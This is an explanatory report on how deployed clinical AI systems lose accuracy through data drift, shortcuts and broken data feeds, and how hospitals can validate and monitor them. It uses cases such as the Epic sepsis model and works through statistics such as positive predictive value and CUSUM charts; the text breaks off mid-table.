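# Detecting Data Drift and Robustness Failures in Deployed Clinical AI, and Whether Users Can Tell What Has Gone Wrong

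## How a clinical AI system can go wrong after deployment

Clinical AI systems use data the hospital already holds to estimate something about a patient, such as the chance of developing sepsis or whether a mammogram shows a tumor. Most of them rely on machine learning. Developers fit a statistical model to the records of past patients, and hospitals then apply it to new ones. This works as long as the new patients, and the records staff keep about them, resemble the old. But hospitals change all the time, and a model can lose accuracy long after it passed its tests. It usually keeps producing predictions without warning, which is why *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for measuring changes in data, refers to “silent failures”.

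In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital were reporting more sepsis alerts than they could cope with, and the hospital switched the alerts off. This was three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool made by the electronic health record company Epic Systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan alerted staff at a score of 6.

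*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. It compared the third week before the first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as the hospitals cancelled elective surgery. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients who triggered one rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later there were more than 1,500 alerts a day.

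Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right. Patients in hospital that spring were sicker on average than people awaiting elective operations, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The absence of low-risk patients cannot explain the whole increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be a rate of 14%, and the actual rate was 21%. The other alerts must have come from patients who were sicker, or whose illness resembled sepsis in the data. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) take the second view in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that took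 the model out of use, so their judgment is informed, but the letter does not count true and false alerts.

### Dataset shift and its three forms

The Michigan case is the letter's main example of dataset shift. This report uses the term for any difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Finlayson and colleagues use it only for differences that make a system underperform, but the wider sense is more useful here because many differences do no harm.

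X stands for the inputs (age, temperature, the pixels of an image) and Y for the outcome. P(X) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(Y) is the prevalence of the condition. P(Y|X), which the model estimates, is the chance of the condition given the inputs. The joint distribution P(X,Y) equals both P(Y|X) × P(X) and P(X|Y) × P(Y). Dataset shift is any change in P(X,Y), and its three standard forms differ in which factor changes.

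Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a model built on younger patients that a hospital then uses for older ones. An 80-year-old's risk, given her test results, has not changed, but the training data included few people like her. In prevalence shift, also called label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, more patients have influenza in January than in June, but the illness looks the same in both months. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). When an effective new treatment arrives, patients with the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol have fewer heart attacks than before, so a model fitted to earlier records overestimates their risk.

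Shifts in healthcare occur together more often than alone, according to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, and COVID-19 plausibly brought all three types to Michigan at once. Terminology varies. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. It calls a change in P(Y) "target drift" and counts a manufacturer's decision to move the alert threshold as concept drift, although that decision does not change the patients.

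### Drift, fragility, broken feeds and misuse

These forms describe the data. A hospital also needs to know how the trouble arose, because the remedies differ.

Data drift is dataset shift that develops over time at a site where the model is already in use. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model of cardiovascular risk in England whose predictions moved steadily away from observed rates, most likely because more and more people were taking statins.

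A robustness failure is a loss of accuracy under conditions that the system should tolerate, such as a different scanner or a different hospital, and it can occur as soon as the system is deployed. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Coiera and Liu, 2022) cites a system for reading thyroid ultrasound scans that caught 92% of cancers in its original setting, about as many as human readers, but 84% at other hospitals. Some robustness failures occur because the system relies on a shortcut, which is a cue, such as the scanner model, that predicted the diagnosis in the training data but has no medical link to it.

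A data feed can also break while the patients and the medicine stay the same. The supplement describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly after the hospital switched data management programs from CareVue to MetaVision, which stored the same measurements in a slightly different way. Someone who looked only at the numbers might have concluded that the patients had changed. Researchers changed the format of the input, and the model then worked with both programs.

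Simple misuse can produce poor results even when the system has not broken. Coiera and Liu borrow terms from drug licensing, calling use “on-label” for patients and settings with good evidence and “off-label” for all others. For example, an inpatient sepsis score may do badly when a clinic applies it to outpatients, yet remain as good as ever on the wards.

The line between data drift and a robustness failure is not always clear. Rotalinti and colleagues report a breast screening case in which a software update to the mammography equipment changed the brightness values in the images. Although the AI had not changed, the rate at which women were recalled for further tests tripled. For the hospital this was data drift, because the images had changed on a particular day, but the developer could equally call it a robustness failure, because a model for reading mammograms should keep working after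 a routine update.

### What the measures of performance register

Whether someone notices a shift depends partly on which measure they watch. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition, and it is the figure that clinicians experience, since they deal with alerts one after another. It follows from the other two and the prevalence:

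positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the prevalence of the condition falls from 10% to 2%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
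| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

The model has not changed, but staff who used to find nearly half of its alerts correct now find one in seven correct, and they might reasonably conclude that the software has deteriorated. A technician who tracked only the number of alerts would see it fall from 170 to 114 and might think that things had improved.

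Figures like these are common. The sepsis model in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6% across 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. At a prevalence of 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 36%.

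Researchers often summarize a model's performance in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model in the previous paragraph scored 0.86. A pure prevalence shift does not change the AUROC, because it compares a patient who has the condition with one who doesn't, regardless of how many of each the hospital has.

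Calibration is more vulnerable to prevalence shift. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. In the worked example, the odds of disease across all patients drop from 1 to 9 to 1 to 49, and by Bayes' rule the odds for every patient shrink by the same factor, about 0.18. A patient whose results used to indicate a 47% risk now has a 14% risk, but the model still outputs 47%. Prevalence shift therefore changes P(Y|X), as concept drift does, but a hospital can calculate the factor and correct for it, whereas there is no such formula for concept drift. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on finding early cancer in the esophagus, lists the steps that must account for a new prevalence: recalibrating the model, setting the cut-off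 for an alert, and assessing performance.

This arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, but they often differ between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that compared the Epic model at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's summary. By the formula alone, alerts should have been more trustworthy at hospitals with more sepsis. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

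The Epic model also had a weakness that can be explained without the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, which the paper describes as substantially worse than the developer's own figure. Epic has since revised the model, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

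### Where the changes come from

Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behavior. They turn the list into 14 questions for a hospital to ask about its models.

Technology covers the devices, codes and software that produce the model's inputs. For example, doctors measure a protein called troponin to detect heart damage. Older tests were positive almost only after a heart attack, while the newer high-sensitivity tests are positive in many other situations. A model that treats detectable troponin as a sign of a heart attack will start making errors as soon as the laboratory switches to the newer test. A change in diagnostic codes can also cause errors. When US insurers and hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, one in six diagnostic categories immediately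 rose or fell by more than 20%, even though patients' health had not changed, according to an analysis of claims from over 18 million adults that Finlayson and colleagues cite.

Changes in population and setting include new patient groups, new treatments, seasons, changes in how common a disease is, and unforeseen events such as COVID-19. When an urban hospital buys rural practices, for example, its patient population changes. A model that predicted outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital where researchers developed it and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.

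A software team would find changes in behavior the hardest group to anticipate. After the US Medicare agency introduced new billing codes and payment categories for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, and the reported death rate among these patients fell. Doctors' ordering habits also matter. One study found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time at which the doctor ordered the test was more useful to a predictive model than the result. If a hospital adds such a test to a standard bundle for every admission, risk scores can rise even though patients are no sicker. The AI itself can also change behavior, for instance when radiologists come to rely on it (automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it).

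The paper describes its list as incomplete and gives no frequencies, so a hospital can use the list to decide where to look but not to estimate how often each cause leads to harm.

### A diagnostic program from the 1970s

Doctors met these problems half a century ago with AAPHelp, a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that Lea and Jones revisited in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. Tim de Dombal's team developed it at the University of Leeds. A clinician filled in a paper form, an operator typed the answers into a computer, and within 20 minutes the program produced a list of possible diagnoses with a probability for each. In Leeds it was right 92% of the time and outperformed specialist surgeons, but *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning*, by Lilford, reports that it was right only 65% of the time in Copenhagen.

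AAPHelp was simple enough that we can see what went wrong. It used Bayes' rule to combine how common each disease was, P(Y), with how often each symptom occurred in each disease, P(X|Y), both taken from Leeds data. *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*, by A Country Doctor, reproduces a passage from the 2024 article in which Lea and Jones explain that pancreatitis presented differently in Copenhagen, possibly because of drinking habits, and that people there described their pain differently. The Leeds data also left out patients with urinary stones or inflamed fallopian tubes, whom the Danish hospital included. The Leeds team responded by collecting larger and more varied data from several countries, and the gaps between sites were much smaller in later studies of more than 15,000 patients.

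Even with more varied data, a program's accuracy can fall over time. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-year audit at a Scottish center, during which the program's accuracy fell from 78% to 55%. The program was at first more accurate than every clinician but ended below the average of the resident doctors, whose accuracy stayed stable. The decline resembles data drift, but it may have come from a change in how doctors used the program. One of the original researchers recalls, in an unpublished observation, that doctors gradually stopped consulting it about obvious cases. If so, the program may have been no worse on any given patient in the last year than in the first, and its accuracy may have fallen because it was used on harder cases.

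### The question for users

Finlayson and colleagues ask whether clinicians are adequately prepared to recognize when an AI system is failing. Their question covers three tasks: noticing that one output is wrong, noticing a pattern of errors, and identifying the cause.

To notice a wrong output, a clinician needs to know the patient and have an opinion independent of the model's. Even then, it is hard to tell whether a risk score is wrong. If Epic's model were perfectly calibrated, a patient with a score of exactly 6 would have a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in the next six hours, so a false alert about that patient would be consistent with the model working as designed.

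A pattern shows only across many patients, and each clinician sees a fraction of them. Average accuracy can also hide a decline in one group of patients, and by the time clinicians detect a decline, the model may already have done significant harm, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns. The Michigan nurses did spot a pattern, but it was large and sudden and interrupted their work, and they noticed the number of alerts rather than the errors among them. AAPHelp's decline in Scotland was more gradual, averaging about one and a half percentage points a year.

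Identifying the cause of a failure requires knowledge from outside the ward, such as whether the laboratory has a new test, whether the IT department installed an update last week, or whether billing incentives have changed. Clinicians have some of this knowledge, and Finlayson and colleagues want them to report changes in practice that they notice. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that performance can fall when the inputs, the prevalence or the relation between them changes, so accuracy figures alone can't identify the cause. In November 2021, nineteen months after Michigan switched off its alerts, Wong and colleagues still could not say how much of the increase in alerts came from sicker patients and how much from a model that no longer fitted them.

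## Testing for fragility before clinical use

Some failures are already in a model when a hospital receives it. Shortcuts are the main example, and developers' usual test cannot detect them.

### How a model learns a shortcut

Training adjusts a model to fit the labels as closely as possible, without separating medical cues from other cues. If patients X-rayed on one machine have pneumonia more often than other patients, any trace the machine leaves in the image helps the model predict pneumonia. Developers then typically test the model on a random portion of the same data, which they held back from training. Those images come from the same machines and have the same imbalance, so relying on the machine's trace also raises the test score.

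Zech, Badgeley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from an Indiana network. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The same network scored 0.805 when tested on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 when tested on NIH images alone.

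A model can have a higher AUROC on pooled data than on either hospital's data alone, because AUROC measures how often the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, and in pooled data the two can come from different hospitals. About 91% of the pooled images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. In 73% of pairs, therefore, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so a model that uses only the hospital ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and the model is right half the time. Its expected AUROC is then 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital. A network could also easily learn to recognize the hospital from the image. One that they trained to do this was correct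 for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images.

They then deliberately varied the imbalance. Each new set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia. Only the split of cases between the hospitals differed. With an even split, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. With a roughly tenfold difference between the hospitals, the internal score rose but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The size of the drop is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval for its score of 0.815 (0.745 to 0.885) is below the internal score.

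Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for shortcuts within a single dataset. Their network detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. From the same X-rays, other networks could identify the scanner model almost perfectly and could often tell whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUROC 0.79). A model that used only the scanner, the department, the order and similar facts, without the image, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89. The researchers then built test sets that matched patients with and without fractures on more and more variables. The network's AUROC fell to 0.76 when they matched on age and sex, to 0.67 when they added body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, about chance, when they also added the hospital details. The network had learned which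 patients tend to have fractures and how the hospital handles them, but little about what a fracture looks like. Another team's hip-fracture model, however, kept an AUROC of 0.99 under the same kind of matching, although its data offered fewer details to match on.

The third classic case involves a classifier already approved for the European market. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after drawing on the skin with a violet surgical marker. The classifier called 17 of the 107 benign moles melanoma without the ink and 58 with it, so specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. When the researchers cropped out the ink, the classifier made three such errors. They suspect that ink was more common on melanomas than on benign moles in the training photographs. The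 AUROC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 because the ink pushed the scores of many benign moles past the alert threshold but still left most of them ranked below the melanomas. Anyone who looked only at the AUROC would have missed most of the loss in specificity.

### Whether current models still do this

Many newer systems build on foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to particular tasks. This broader training seems to have weakened some shortcuts but not removed them.

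Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so a drain on the X-ray is a sign that someone has already made the diagnosis. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text. Five of them detected collapsed lungs better when patients had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision-recall score. They therefore did worse on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on the internal layers of one of the six models and found a much smaller gap, with an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, compared with 0.940 and 0.770 for an older network. Wrong labels may partly explain the small gap, because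 three of the five "no drain" images the researchers inspected did show a drain.

In pathology, a model's likely shortcut is to recognize the hospital, since laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested whether the images that each of ten foundation models represents as most similar share a cancer type or a hospital. Cancer type dominated in only one model. A later evaluation of 20 models, summarized in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), found robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 is full robustness. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training against stain and scanner differences raised the score of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, and that the scores converged on about 0.9.

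These scores describe what a model represents, and Sourget and colleagues caution that a model may encode a fact without using it in its predictions. In the study of ten models, however, the errors did tend to be related to the hospital. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), differences between scanners and sites can coincide with real differences in disease, so correcting too strongly for the hospital may erase both.

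General-purpose models have shown a related weakness. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Microsoft researchers gave six leading models of the time, including GPT-5, medical questions that came with images. The models often answered correctly even after the researchers removed the image. Newer models have since replaced those six, but the finding also reveals a flaw in the benchmarks, because a question that a model can answer without the image does not test whether it can read the image.

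### External and local validation

A hospital can start by testing the model on data that wasn't used to develop it. External validation uses other hospitals' data, and local validation uses the hospital's own past records. Both catch failures caused by shortcuts that work only at the training site, or by differences in patients and equipment. The drop in accuracy can be large. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 competition in which the best skin-lesion algorithm's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on data closer to clinical practice.

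A model that works at one outside hospital may still fail at the next. When Zech and colleagues trained a network on Mount Sinai images alone, it did not perform significantly worse in Indiana (AUC 0.756) than at Mount Sinai (0.802), but it did at the NIH (0.717). Local validation therefore matters more to a hospital than many results from elsewhere. Neither local nor external validation can reveal a shortcut that works everywhere. Patients with treated collapsed lungs have drains in every hospital, so a model that relies on drains can pass any number of external tests. Stored records may also differ from the live data a model receives in use.

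### Results by subgroup and by device

An average can hide a failure in one group of patients, on one machine or for one diagnosis. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five open models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each of seven findings. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs, yet wrote fluent explanations of why the lungs looked normal, which would have given a clinician no hint of the error. Their overall accuracy was 53% and 52%, barely above chance, so the average was already a warning. MedGemma-4B is a better example of a failure hidden by the average. It had the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but found only 38% of the collapsed lungs, and although it caught 95% of cases of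 atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), it wrongly flagged 68% of the images without it.

Breaking results down by device is also an easy way to check for shortcuts. If the AUROC is clearly lower within each scanner than for all scanners together, the model may be using differences between scanners to make its predictions, just as the pneumonia network used differences between hospitals. Such breakdowns miss groups that nobody recorded and are unreliable for small ones. In a study of skin-lesion AI that Pham and colleagues cite, 96% of the participants were White, so there were too few others to say much about how the AI performs on darker skin.

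### Stress tests

In a stress test, the tester changes one thing and watches the output. The violet ink was such a test: the mole stayed the same, so the ink must have caused any change in the score. Kale and Bajwa combined two kinds of change. They rotated each X-ray by up to two degrees, altered its brightness by up to 5% and compressed it, none of which should affect the answer. They also replaced it with another patient's X-ray that had the opposite label, which should. Their score is

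grounding = P(answer changes after the swap) − P(answer changes after the mild edit)

MedGemma scored 0.42, HuatuoGPT-Vision 0.09 and Qwen2.5-VL 0.08. The test needs the swap because a model that always answers "no" is perfectly stable under mild edits. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that makes more specific changes to real chest X-rays to test whether a model responds to the right finding. Its results suggest that leading diagnostic models still use shortcuts.

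For models that use health records, a tester can delete a laboratory result, change its unit or move the time of the order. A switch to new software broke the intensive-care model, and replaying old measurements in the new system's format could have exposed the fault. Stress tests are better than the other steps at establishing causes, but they cover only the changes that someone thought of, and an artificial edit may not resemble what happens on the wards.

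### The silent run

Before staff see any output, the hospital can run the model on live data and only log its predictions. This is often called a silent trial, and also a silent evaluation or shadow mode. Finlayson and colleagues recommend it whenever a model moves to a new setting.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasounds to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the AUROC was 0.90. In a silent run from August to December 2020, with 523 kidneys, it was 0.50, and the model classed every kidney as obstructed. The team noticed that the new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61) and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC to only 0.51. The main cause was the file format.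 The original images were JPEG files, whose compression slightly alters the picture, and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent run with 711 kidneys, but it still classed nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys as obstructed.

A silent trial catches faults of this kind, which stored data can hide, and measures performance on the hospital's current patients. It cannot show what clinicians will do with the output, including whether they will trust it too much. A short trial also misses seasonal changes, and outcomes such as surgery may not occur for months. Hospitals differ in how they run silent trials, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance exists. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, the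 international collaboration Project CANAIRI is now writing guidance, and its lead would like silent trials to become mandatory.

### What later monitoring takes from the silent run

Monitoring for drift requires reference data, and data from the silent run are a better choice than the training data. The silent run provides inputs, scores and outcomes from the hospital where the model will be used, before the model can influence those outcomes. After launch, staff may treat flagged patients early and prevent the event that the model predicted. The training data differ from the hospital's data from the start, so using them as the reference would set off alarms on the first day.

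The reference period should begin only once the data feed works. If Kwong's team had used their first silent run as the reference, an AUROC of 0.50 would have counted as normal. Ideally the period covers a full year, or at least the seasons that matter for the disease, and leaves out known disruptions. It should also stay fixed until the hospital deliberately changes the model or the equipment. If the hospital compares each month's figures only with the previous month's, a slow decline like that of AAPHelp in Scotland never looks large.

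The same log can provide baselines for subgroups. In the second kidney run, the AUROC was 0.89 on Philips machines, 0.92 on Samsung and 0.93 on Toshiba, so a later figure of 0.89 would be normal for Philips but could indicate a decline for Toshiba. Baselines from small groups are less reliable. The reported sensitivity for girls was 100%, but only six of their kidneys were obstructed, so the true sensitivity could be just over 50%.

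Alarm limits depend on how much a figure normally varies. Suppose a model flags 10% of 400 patients a week. Chance alone gives the weekly share a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 1.5 percentage points, so limits three standard deviations from 10% are 5.5% and 14.5%. A stable system would cross them about once in 370 weeks, but a hospital that tracked 50 such figures would still get about seven false alarms a year. For a subgroup of 40 patients a week, the upper limit would be 24%. The flagged share could double to 20% without triggering an alarm in most weeks, so the hospital would have to pool several weeks of data. Holidays and staffing also make real weeks vary more than chance predicts, and the hospital can measure this extra variation during the silent run. The log from that run also serves as the comparison sample for statistical tests of whether the inputs have changed.

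### How little evidence comes with cleared products

Hospitals might expect the manufacturer to have done much of this testing. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for clinical trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
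|---|---|---|
| Registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient outcomes such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the 34 trials. Twenty-five of the trials had no more than 500 participants, and nine reported results by subgroup. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not have to run a new prospective trial.

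The count understates how much testing takes place. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in FDA documents, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies or see companies' internal tests. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI. But hospitals can use only the evidence available to them, and the public record often lacks basic facts. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an analysis of 691 devices cleared up to 2023, found a sample size for 47% of them, the study sites for 18% and the participants' demographics for 4.5%. For most products, a hospital therefore cannot check whether the test patients resembled its own.

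## Monitoring accuracy when outcomes are known

The most direct way to check a model in use is to compare its predictions with what later happened to the patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found plans for this comparison for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. A hospital that wants to make the comparison usually has to collect the outcomes itself, and what it can learn depends on how good the outcome data are and how soon they arrive.

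### Where labels come from

Some labels are events that the hospital records anyway, such as a death, a transfer to intensive care or a readmission. These are hard to dispute, but a prediction of readmission within 30 days can't be scored until the 30 days have passed. Other labels are diagnoses that clinicians write in the notes or coders assign after discharge, and these also shift when documentation or billing rules change. For image-reading systems, the usual label is the radiologist's report, which is ready within hours or days. But the report is an opinion, and the radiologist may have seen the AI's output before forming it. If both missed a cancer, it may not be discovered for a year or more.

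In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems through routine use at a large healthcare organization. Checks based on outcomes lagged because labels came late and depended on how staff documented care.

When the record has no reliable label, experts can review a sample of cases, but this is expensive and experts disagree. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which seven radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, half of which a model had classified as positive. All seven agreed on 52 images, and they split four to three on 11. The median kappa between pairs of radiologists was 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that matched one of these radiologists exactly could look mediocre when scored against another's labels.

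Even rare errors in the labels can distort the results when the condition is also rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. A model flags 27 of them, a miss rate of 10%, and also flags 10% of the patients without sepsis. If coders wrongly record sepsis in 2% of the 970 patients who don't have it, the records show about 49 cases. The model flagged 29 of these, so its miss rate appears to be 41%. If the coding error stays constant, a hospital can still detect a decline in the model because the apparent miss rate will change. A change in the coders' habits is harder to handle because it can change the apparent miss rate in the same way as a change in the model.

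The model can also influence who gets a label. Doctors order biopsies mainly for patients with a suspicious result, and an AI's output is now part of what makes a result suspicious. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, trace this problem, known as verification bias, to work on diagnostic tests in the 1980s. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and the AI flags 80 of them. If every flagged patient has a biopsy but only one in ten of the others does, the hospital will find all 80 flagged cancers and 2 of the 20 missed ones. Sensitivity then appears to be 98% instead of 80%. If the hospital randomly chose which unflagged patients to biopsy, it can correct the figure by counting each of those 2 cancers ten times. This correction doesn't work if doctors chose the patients because of their symptoms.

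### Monitoring as a repeated hypothesis test

Measured accuracy varies from week to week even when nothing has changed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* uses two terms from industrial quality control to describe changes in accuracy. Common-cause variation is the ordinary fluctuation of a stable system, and special-cause variation has a specific source that someone should look for.

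*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* treats the choice between them as a hypothesis test. M₀ is the model's performance in the reference period, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop that the hospital is willing to tolerate:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The hospital raises an alarm when the data would be very unlikely under H₀. Choosing τ is a clinical decision because it depends on how much a missed case or a needless alert would harm the patient. With τ at zero, a large hospital system would have enough data to raise alarms over trivial differences. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) lists this among the drawbacks of automated monitoring, since a statistically significant change may trigger an update that clinicians consider unnecessary.

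An alarm when H₀ is true is a false alarm, or type I error. The power of the test is its probability of detecting a real change. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, a hospital needs about 70 patients who have the condition.

That calculation is for a single test, but monitoring repeats the test indefinitely. A hospital that tested each week's data at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The definitions used for monitoring therefore need to include time. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm during a stated period in which nothing has changed. Many papers instead report the average time between false alarms. Detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm, and power is the probability that the alarm comes within a stated time after the change. With a given amount of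 data, a hospital can have fewer false alarms only if it accepts a longer delay.

### A CUSUM chart step by step

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and was first used in factories. It adds up small pieces of evidence, so a change too small to notice in any one week eventually becomes visible.

Take a model that misses 10% of patients with a condition, at a hospital that wants to know if the miss rate rises to 20%. After each confirmed case, staff add the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 20% than at 10%:

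miss: ln(0.20 / 0.10) = +0.693

catch: ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.118

The sum never falls below zero. Otherwise, a long period of good performance could push it so low that a later decline would take longer to detect. The hospital raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit, here 3. Starting from zero, five misses in a row are enough to reach it. The sum can also reach the limit over a longer period if misses make up more than about one case in seven, because the additions then outweigh the subtractions.

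At a miss rate of 10%, the average step is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 = −0.037, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 20%, the average step is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = +0.044, and the sum climbs. It reaches the limit sooner than this slope suggests, because the floor at zero cancels part of each run of catches. A standard approximation gives the average number of cases before an alarm for a limit h:

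after a rise to 20%: (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / 0.0444

with the rate still at 10%: (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0367

For a limit of 3, this gives detection after about 46 confirmed cases and a false alarm about every 438 cases. The table gives these figures in weeks for a hospital with five confirmed cases a week.

| Alarm limit | Cases until detection | Weeks | Cases between false alarms | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
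| 2 | 26 | 5 | 120 | 24 |
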